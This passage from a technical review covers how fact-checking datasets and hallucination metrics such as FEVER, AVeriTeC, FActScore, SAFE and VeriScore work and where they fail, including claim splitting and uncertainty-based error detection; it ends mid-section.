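Old evidence causes a different problem. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) describes a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. Fact-checkers found no comparable official statistics and rejected the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. A system that retrieved this document and ignored its date might answer "supported", and one that discarded it as out of date would answer "not enough information", neither of which matches the fact-checkers' verdict.

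Sources can also contradict one another. Thorne and colleagues found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st largest and another ranked it 42nd. With only three verdicts to choose from, an annotator's verdict on a claim about that rank depends on which page they read.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of real claims, added a fourth verdict for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers both sources that disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omitting context. These are different faults, because evidence can agree entirely with a cherry-picked claim, and the system then has to work out what the speaker left out.

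### Predictable claims and short searches

One objection to FEVER is that a program can often guess the verdict from the claim alone, because annotators who alter sentences on request leave clues in their wording. During trials of FEVER, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without simply adding "not". The designers changed the interface to discourage this, but clues remained. Aly and colleagues cite a later experiment in which a classifier that saw only the claims chose the right verdict about 62% of the time, against 33% for always giving the same answer. The first FEVER system, which also used evidence, was right 51% of the time.

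A classifier that reads only the claim returns no evidence sentences, so under FEVER's evidence requirement it scores only on claims it correctly labels "not enough information". But high label accuracy on FEVER is still poor evidence that a model has learned to compare claims with sources.

Another objection is that most of the searches are short. Only 17% of FEVER claims needed more than one sentence of evidence, and 12% drew on evidence from more than one page. The riots claim is therefore unusually demanding. All the evidence also comes from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, where the most important facts usually appear.

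FEVEROUS addresses both objections. Its 87,026 claims average 25 words, and the evidence can come from any part of a page, including tables. Annotators wrote each claim by combining information from four consecutive sentences or a table they were given, sometimes with facts from elsewhere on Wikipedia. During annotation, Aly and colleagues monitored whether particular words went with particular verdicts. Their classifier that saw only the claim was right 58% of the time, just above the 56% that a program could get by always answering "supported". Annotators also had to select evidence for "not enough information", which prevents a program from scoring a third of the points by always giving that answer, as it could on FEVER.

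The new task was much harder. The first FEVEROUS system found complete evidence and the right verdict for only 18% of claims. People also found the search hard, and annotators chose identical evidence for only 42% of claims. When they did, their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.65 overall. Most disagreements about verdicts therefore arose when annotators had chosen different evidence.

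FEVEROUS still consists of claims that people wrote for the dataset. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover cherry-picking, a common way to mislead people with facts that are true in isolation.

### When nobody has published the refutation

Glockner and colleagues object that systems in the FEVER tradition rely on finding a text that contradicts a claim in order to refute it. These systems can refute the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network by finding a page that says it broadcasts in Spanish. But false stories often spread because reliable information is scarce, so a contradicting text may not exist when a fact-checker first sees the claim.

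Glockner and colleagues' main example is the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. No reputable source had any reason to publish that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance that manufacturers harvest from sharks. This kind of refutation requires what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, meaning assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for the claim.

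To find out how common such cases are, they read 100 PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checks of false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or similar material, and sorted the rest by the main way the fact-checker had refuted the claim.

| Main method of refutation | Claims | Source guarantee needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 | No |
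| Evidence against the reasoning behind the claim | 35 | Yes |
| Tracing the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| No trusted evidence for the claim | 5 | No |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | No |

By this count, a system that searches only for direct contradictions could refute 20 of the 75 claims. It could not easily learn to handle the rest from their wording, because showing that a claim rests on a particular mistake requires knowing where the claim came from. Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, a direct refutation exists, and a system that retrieves the article may appear to succeed. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence, and they found that every existing dataset of real misinformation either contained it or had insufficient evidence for its verdicts.

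The sample is small and comes from two American sites, and the analysis required some judgement because fact-checkers often combine methods. The conclusion also applies only to misinformation that journalists chose to investigate. Many errors by language models, such as a wrong date or author, are more like the Telemundo claim because an ordinary reference work can refute them. The objection is therefore much weaker for checking a chatbot's biography of a novelist than for checking a rumour about a new vaccine.

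For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. An annotator broke each fact-check into questions and answered them from the web, using a search tool that showed only pages published before the claim. They could not cite the fact-check itself. A second annotator then saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict. If the two annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated the process, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed.

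The scoring also had to change, because different web pages can contain the same fact. The scoring method matches a system's questions and answers with the annotators' so that the total similarity in wording is as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of annotated pairs. A verdict counts only if the resulting score passes a threshold. This generalises the FEVER rule from exact to approximate matches, but a system can still lose credit for pursuing a valid line of inquiry that the annotators did not think of.

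Schlichtkrull and colleagues only partly answer Glockner and colleagues. The date limit is approximate because Google sometimes misdates pages, and they estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites. They record who made each claim, so that a system can generate questions about that person's reasons, but they do not provide a source guarantee. Discarding claims on which annotators kept disagreeing makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes some of the hardest cases. Journalists mostly investigate claims they suspect are false, so 62% of the test claims are refuted, and a program that always answers "refuted" would be 62% accurate.

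### Verdicts from language models

The text-generating models that Vykopal and colleagues survey can give a verdict without special training, and they already store facts about many of the claims they check. This makes their accuracy harder to interpret, because a model may reach the correct verdict without using the evidence.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims with and without the annotated evidence. They used only supported and refuted claims. On a balanced sample from FEVEROUS, where guessing would give 50%, the models were right about 61–64% of the time from the claim alone and 76–82% with evidence. They beat chance without evidence even though Aly and colleagues had removed most of the clues in the wording of FEVEROUS claims. On ClimateFEVER, a set of real claims about climate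 change, the models were right 72–83% of the time without evidence, and evidence added at most eight points.

The models also used evidence less well when it was surrounded by other text. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence at different points in an irrelevant passage about llamas. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came at the beginning or end. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell to 64% accuracy in its worst FEVEROUS result, close to its score with no evidence.

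On AVeriTeC, retrieval makes a clearer difference. In the development-set results listed in *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o without evidence gave the right verdict for 53.2% of claims, while always answering "refuted" would have scored 61%. Two fact-checking systems that use evidence, InFact and HerO, reached 72.4% and 75.2%.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model give a verdict and cite its evidence, then deleted the cited sentences and asked for a new verdict. A model that depended on those sentences should switch to "not enough information". They define immediate sensitivity as 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is accuracy before the deletion and *a*₁ is accuracy after it.

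After ordinary training on FEVER, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the right verdict for 96% of claims. It kept about 89% of that accuracy without the evidence it had cited, a sensitivity of only 11%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memorised knowledge. That is probably part of the reason, but they had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary training gave the model no examples of that answer. When they added training examples with the evidence removed, sensitivity rose to 99% and accuracy on FEVER hardly changed, but accuracy on ClimateFEVER was about ten points lower than after ordinary training.

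This matters when a language model wrote the claim, because a checker that relies on its memory may draw on the same false information that produced the error.

### Retrieval errors and judgement errors

An overall accuracy figure does not show whether a system failed to find the evidence or misread it. To separate these errors, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked the same 293 claims under two conditions. The claims included 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later version of FEVER with claims written to defeat existing systems. In one condition, the system searched small stores that held only annotated evidence. In the other, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages for each claim. Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, gave the verdicts in both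 conditions.

With the small stores, one search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had some. The system still judged only 81% of FEVER claims, 74% of FEVER 2.0 claims and 65% of AVeriTeC claims correctly. With the full collections, these figures fell to 62%, 57% and 36%. The next table shows where the errors arose on claims with annotated evidence.

| Point of failure | Small stores | Full collections |
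|---|---|---|
| Annotated evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found by the search | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before the verdict | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence available, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, "complete" means only that the model received some passage from every page the annotators had cited, and that passage might not be the relevant one. When evidence is missing, it may not be the cause of an error, since other pages may contain the same facts.

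Many of the judgement errors were answers of "not enough information" to claims that had a definite verdict and complete evidence. The system made 33 such errors with the small stores. In 15 of them, the model itself gave that answer. For example, it did not mark the claim that a film was a horror film as refuted when the evidence described the film as science fiction. In the other 18, automatic safety rules overrode the model's definite verdict.

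One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence, and its reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it output the verdict "supported". A rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule required extra evidence for claims that report what someone said. The word "declared" triggered this rule for a claim about the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county, even though the claim quoted nobody. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65.

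On FEVER and FEVER 2.0 combined, the system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence, both with the small stores and with the full Wikipedia, although it found that evidence less often in the full Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell only on claims labelled "not enough information", from 49 of 65 correct with the small stores to 14 with the full Wikipedia. The small stores often contained nothing about the subject of these claims, so it was easy to abstain. In the full Wikipedia, the system found related pages and usually gave a definite verdict. It may have been overconfident, but some of the labels may also be wrong, as the volunteers found in 2018. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check which explanation was right.

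More searching did not solve the problem. An agent that chose its own searches used about eight to eleven model calls per claim on the full collections, compared with about one for the simple system. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate, a difference within the margin of error. Small differences are hard to interpret because a second run of the simple system changed 32 of its 293 verdicts. Those 293 claims were also used to develop the system. A stronger model might make better use of extra searches.

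In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with irrelevant passages. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined to give a definite verdict far more often and was no more accurate when it gave one. Asking the smaller model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence, the systems they tested still gave a definite verdict on 7–14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember a fact that the passages do not contain.

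## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring them

FEVER's claims are short, so one verdict is usually enough for each. When a language model writes a biography, it produces dozens of statements, some true and some false, and a single verdict describes the text badly. If one error makes the whole text "unsupported", a biography with one wrong date gets the same verdict as one that is entirely invented. A verdict based on the majority of the statements would not show that the date is wrong.

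Judging an answer sentence by sentence can be too coarse, because a single sentence can contain several claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some earlier researchers added a "partly supported" label for such cases, but annotators can easily disagree about when it applies.

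### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues score "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information. The automatic version of their method has five steps:

1. A researcher asks a model for a text, for example with the prompt "Tell me a bio of" and a name, and sets aside any refusals.
2. A second language model splits each sentence of the text into atomic facts.
3. A search program retrieves passages for each fact from a chosen knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia.
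4. A verifying model reads the passages and judges whether the fact is true or false.
5. The researcher reports the share of facts that the source supports.

If *A* is the list of atomic facts in an answer *y*, and *C* is the knowledge source, the score of the answer is

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it did not refuse. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Strictly, the score measures faithfulness to Wikipedia rather than factual correctness.

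In the first experiment, a model split biographies of 183 people into facts, annotators corrected the splits, and others labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores are now of historical interest, since all three systems date from 2022 or 2023. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a text.

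Irrelevant facts lower a system's score in these figures. Of PerplexityAI's results, 64.9% were supported facts, 11.1% were unsupported, 14.8% were irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. The irrelevant facts often appeared because it had copied unrelated search results. Without them, its score would have been about 85%.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version comes within two percentage points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three systems. One variant, which combined a small Llama model with a second statistical check, was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Nobody can know in advance which variant will suit a new model, so they advise running two. An accurate average can also hide wrong verdicts on individual facts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When ChatGPT acted as the verifier, it judged individual facts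 better than the Llama variant did, but its averages were often worse because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, and few errors in the other direction offset these.

### What the successors changed

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check answers on any subject. It also added two steps after the split, in which a language model rewrites vague references, such as "the book", and then discards claims irrelevant to the question.

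SAFE also changed the score, because FActScore rewards short answers. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *n* the total number of claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that an answer needs to count as complete. Then precision is *P* = *S*/*n*, recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), and

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

Suppose *K* is 20. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89. FActScore would rank the four-claim answer higher.

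The choice of *K* greatly affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that describes SAFE, lists GPT-4 Turbo's score as 95.0 when *K* is 64 and 66.4 when *K* is 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 when *K* was 64.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE extract every statement, including those that nobody could check. SAFE's claims included "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extraction model takes in up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. In GPT-4's output, VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

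Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. But the setup favoured VeriScore, because the raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

VeriScore also merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one label, "unsupported". Song and colleagues did this because annotators who checked 320 claims against search results found 55% supported, only 2.8% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. Most "unsupported" claims are therefore inconclusive, so a low VeriScore is weak evidence that a text is false.

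VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster method built on it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, runs it with GPT-5. The 2026 paper's scores may not be comparable with those of Song and colleagues, who set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from the answers in a domain. The 2026 paper describes *K* as the median number of supported claims, which is lower and so easier to reach. Under either rule, a model's score depends partly on which other models the researchers test.

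Claimify, a claim extractor from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), extracts no claim from a sentence that has several plausible readings if the context does not settle which one is meant. The paper also proposes testing for missing context by checking whether the omission changes the verdict on the claim. The source text implied 99% of Claimify's claims, a tie with one other method, and Claimify was the least likely to leave out context that mattered to the verdict. But leaving out ambiguous sentences also removes them from the score's denominator, so a vague answer may avoid a penalty that a clear one would receive.

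RefChecker (2024) writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). This fixed form keeps claims short and uniform, but it has no obvious place for a qualification. Describing a prize that someone shared with two colleagues in a given year therefore takes several triples, and the verifier has to treat them all as referring to the same prize.

*MiniCheck* (2024) changed the verifier rather than how answers are split into claims. It offers small models that decide whether a document supports a claim, as a cheaper alternative to prompting a large model for every fact. Its test collection, LLM-AggreFact, combines existing fact-checking datasets.

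### One sentence, several scores

In the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, in physics and peace," everything is true except the last word, since her second prize was in chemistry. The sentence's score therefore depends on how it is split into claims.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Prize fields together | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes; won them in physics and peace | 3 of 4 | 75% |
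| Prize fields apart | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes; won one in physics; won one in peace | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Splitting an answer more finely can raise or lower its score. If the splitter adds "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "The Nobel Prize is an award" to the last list, the score rises to 86%. If it instead adds "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Peace Prize", the same error counts twice and the score falls to 67%. Song and colleagues found similar overlap in SAFE's output, where one sentence about a museum became four claims, each repeating part of the one before.

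The equal weights also hide how important an error is. The score would still be 80% if the birth year were wrong instead of the prize. Unlike FActScore, *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk.

### What counts as an atomic claim

"One piece of information" is not a precise unit. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) borrowed a stricter definition from Bertrand Russell, in which an atomic claim states a property of one thing or a relation between two things. They tried several splitting methods on a sentence about the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death. None separated the day, month and year, and none produced the bare claim that he had died. It is hard to say whether these are failures, because few readers would want to check the day and the month separately.

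Small claims are also harder to understand on their own. FActScore's splitter turned part of an actor's biography into "His notable film credits include *The Game*", which does not identify the actor. This may do little harm when the verifier has the actor's Wikipedia page, but a search engine can't tell who "his" refers to. Adding context solves this problem but can also add new assertions. If a splitter replaces "she" with "the Polish-born physicist Marie Curie", the claim also says that she was born in Poland and was a physicist, and the verifier may reject it for a reason unrelated to the original statement.

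Dropping a qualifier can turn a true claim into a false one. A careless splitter could divide the true sentence "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", which is true, and "Marie Curie was the first woman", which is false.

Splitting can also remove the relation between two statements. If a model writes that Curie won the 1903 physics prize because she had discovered radium, both parts pass, since she had discovered radium by then and did win the prize. The causal claim is false because the 1903 prize was for research on radiation, and the citation for her 1911 chemistry prize covered radium. Song and colleagues give a harder example, the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, which can't be split into simpler claims without losing its point.

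Speakers can imply things they don't state. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, annotators broke more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions, including some about what the claim only implied. They could read a professional fact-checker's explanation as they worked, but an automatic splitter usually has no such explanation and may miss what the claim implies.

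True claims can therefore mislead when combined. An answer might state that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, and then that the French Academy of Sciences rejected her candidacy that year. FActScore would give this answer 100% because both statements are true. But their order suggests that the academy rejected her after she had won both prizes, when it actually voted in January and the second prize came in November.

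It would also give 100% to "Marie Curie was a scientist". Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores what an answer leaves out, and give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. F1@*K* penalises short answers, but it counts supported claims regardless of their importance, so a model could reach *K* with trivia.

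### The same biographies under seven splits

Wanner and colleagues tested how much FActScore depends on the way a text is split into claims. They took biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, with 500 people covered by each model, and split the same texts in seven ways. Six methods prompted a language model to do the splitting. The seventh used PredPatt, a program that extracts statements from the grammatical structure of a sentence, with a language model to make the results readable. The figures below are averages over the 12 models.

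| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples based on Russell | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt, one example | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
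| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

Wanner and colleagues conclude that FActScore is sensitive to how an answer is split into claims. Scores ranging from 24.1% to 35.3% across splitting methods support this, but almost all of that range comes from PredPatt, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six methods score within 2.3 points of each other, although the finest split has more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. For comparing averages over thousands of biographies, avoiding a bad splitter seems to matter much more than which reasonable prompt is used.

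The model ranking is a little less stable. All six prompting methods put GPT-4 first and ChatGPT second, but PredPatt put GPT-4 third, behind ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B. The WiCE prompt reversed the order of Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT. Such reversals matter when two models have similar scores.

Wanner and colleagues propose choosing between splits by DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentence they came from. The Russell-based prompt scored highest, at 42.3. Because the measure counts claims, it rewards fine splitting and also rises with redundant or trivial claims such as "Longwood House is a place", which Song and colleagues' annotators considered a fault. A more broadly useful recommendation from Wanner and colleagues is to discard any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that the model under test is not penalized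 for claims the splitter invented.

### When splitting lowers accuracy

FActScore reports the share of an answer's claims that its knowledge source supports, and there is no obvious correct value to compare that share with. Other experiments use texts whose correct overall verdict is already known to test whether splitting helps a system reach that verdict, with mixed results.

One argument for splitting is that a verifier may accept a long claim after finding evidence for only part of it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly when a splitter had left multipart statements whole. However, *MiniCheck* reports that splitting claims, and counting each as supported only if all its parts were, barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller verifiers. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four,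 and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy. *DecMetrics* (2025) used the same rule and found a slight drop, which it attributes to inessential parts that are hard to verify.

This happens partly because errors compound. If a verifier recognises a true claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept all five parts of a true statement only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

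Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran the most systematic study, *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They split texts using the prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE, retrieved evidence for each part, and combined the verifier's scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. They compared this with checking the unsplit text. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%.

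| Texts and verifier | No split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

All three ways of splitting the Wikipedia claims, which average 34 tokens (words or parts of words), made MiniCheck perform worse, but two of them helped AlignScore, a weaker verifier. On the longer ChatGPT answers, FActScore's prompt produced almost nine claims per answer and lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points, while VeriScore's prompt produced about five and raised the score slightly.

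Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting lowers the complexity from *k*ₒ to *k*_d but raises the chance of an error in splitting or retrieval from *e* to *E*. It helps when

*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*).

For illustration, let *e* be 5% and *E* 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 85% on their parts improves overall, from 66.5% to about 72%. A strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% gets worse overall, from about 81% to 76.5%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*, so the formula is only a possible explanation of their results and can't predict how a new system will perform.

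They tested the idea by joining sentences from Bing Chat's answers into texts of one to nine sentences and having GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 with no split to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims and fell back to 0.62 with nine. Another of their tests is weaker evidence for the trade-off. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences but kept the old labels, which could be wrong if an added sentence was unsupported.

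The splitters also failed in different ways. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the errors and found that FActScore's prompt tended to produce redundant fragments, while VeriScore's left out context. Whether some of these count as errors depends on what the splitter is for. For example, VeriScore ignored a sentence saying that a fighter aircraft's success would depend on a variety of factors. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission, but a designer who wants only verifiable claims might consider it correct.

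When GPT-4o reviewed and revised FActScore's splits, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. However, *CREDENCE* (2026), a more formal study of splitting, shows that a model can introduce new faults when it repairs its own split.

More recent work focuses on the evidence that accompanies each part of a claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators gave each sub-claim a verdict and marked the news passages that justified it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged whether each resolved rumour was true or false.

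| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts and matching evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matching evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |

Only the gain to 0.627 was statistically significant, and in that condition the model was given the correct verdict on each part of the rumour. With matching evidence but no verdicts, it scored slightly lower than it did on the unsplit rumour. A working detector has to determine those verdicts itself. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts with a model's predictions, on a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without verdicts or matching evidence lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

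Results on numerical claims also conflict. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting claims improved F1 by 31.6% with entailment models as verifiers. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions lowered accuracy for a language model that reasoned about each claim several times, because some questions led it towards side issues. The model's repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so splitting had little to add. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' view that stronger verifiers benefit less from splitting.

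The type of split also affects accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that accuracy fell when a system sorted a claim's contents into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. Replacing the slots with atomic claims recovered most of the lost accuracy on short claims.

### Preparation or part of the measurement

Fact-checking surveys took from Guo and colleagues a sequence of steps that begins with picking out claims and has no separate step for splitting a paragraph. This suits a politician's single sentence, but when applied to long answers, it makes splitting look like neutral preparation for checking. The summary table in Alansari and Luqman's survey has a similar effect, because it repeats published scores as if each one measured only how well the detector finds errors.

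Belikova and Rykov reject this view in *Mycelium* and treat splitting as part of the detection procedure. They argue that the size of the claims, the context added to them and the filter for verifiable ones determine both what the verifier checks and the score's denominator. Results based on different splits are therefore not interchangeable, even with the same verifier.

The experiments mostly support them, but the size of the effect varies. Among reasonable prompts, it was about two points for average FActScores and almost six points for the accuracy of MiniCheck's verdicts on short Wikipedia claims.

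Two ways of splitting the same sentence can give different scores even when neither contains a mistake, as with the splits of the Curie sentence into four and five claims. A manual check in *VetScore* did not measure this effect, because it covered only mistakes within one way of splitting. It found problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average over all 120.

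Belikova and Rykov suggest converting claim verdicts back into sentence verdicts to make methods easier to compare. The Curie sentence would then count as one sentence with an error under every split in the table, but a reader could no longer tell that the error was the peace prize.

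## Uncertainty and disagreement between samples as signs of error

Uncertainty detectors estimate a language model's uncertainty about its answer, either from the probabilities it assigned to the words or from how much its answers vary when it receives the same question repeatedly. Unlike claim-by-claim checking, they don't need a knowledge source, a search program or a verifier.

### The argument from spread to error

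These detectors rest on an argument with three premises:

1. A model that does not know an answer spreads its probability over several answers, while a model that knows it concentrates on one.
2. A program can measure this spread.
3. A wide spread therefore marks a likely error, and a narrow one a likely truth.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the first premise. When a model faces a question it cannot answer, its output distribution tends to become more uniform, because nothing in its training strongly favours one answer. Kang and colleagues add that uncertain models tend to produce a plausible falsehood instead of indicating uncertainty.

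Suppose we ask a model what year *Frankenstein* was first published. A model that has learned the answer should say 1818 almost every time. A model that hasn't learned it well might say 1818, 1823 or 1831, the last two being the years of later editions. A program could detect this difference by asking ten times and comparing the answers, even without access to the correct year.

Uncertainty and disagreement between samples are imperfect signs of error. A model can assign most of its probability to a false answer, so its samples mostly agree. Different wordings of the same answer can look like uncertainty about the fact even when there is none. Some questions also have several right answers, so samples can differ without any of them being wrong.

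### The probability of a single answer

The cheapest detectors use one answer and the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *x* is the question and *y* is an answer with *L* tokens, the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated given the question and the tokens before it:

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *P*(token *l* | *x*, earlier tokens).

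Every extra token lowers this sum, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one with the same content. Length-normalised log-probability corrects for this by dividing the sum by *L*. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so it contains the same information.

For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an overall probability of 0.36, while a 30-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has one of 0.21. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens gives scores of −0.34 and −0.05, so the longer answer counts as more certain after normalisation.

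Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about one important token. In a ten-token sentence about *Frankenstein*, a model might give the year a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is then 0.88, which is high even though the model was very unsure of the year. Two methods that Kang and colleagues describe, MARS and TokenSAR, address this by giving more weight to tokens that answer the question or carry more of the meaning.

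Shorinwa and colleagues point to another weakness. Each token's probability depends on the tokens already written, so after a model makes a mistake, the rest of the sentence may still be highly likely. In their example, an answer names the United States as the most populous country in 2024 instead of India. The answer as a whole looked confident because most of its tokens were highly likely given the ones before them.

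### From different wordings to different meanings

Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The simplest score averages over the samples. If *s*(*y*) is the length-normalised log-probability of an answer and the program draws *B* answers, the sampled entropy is

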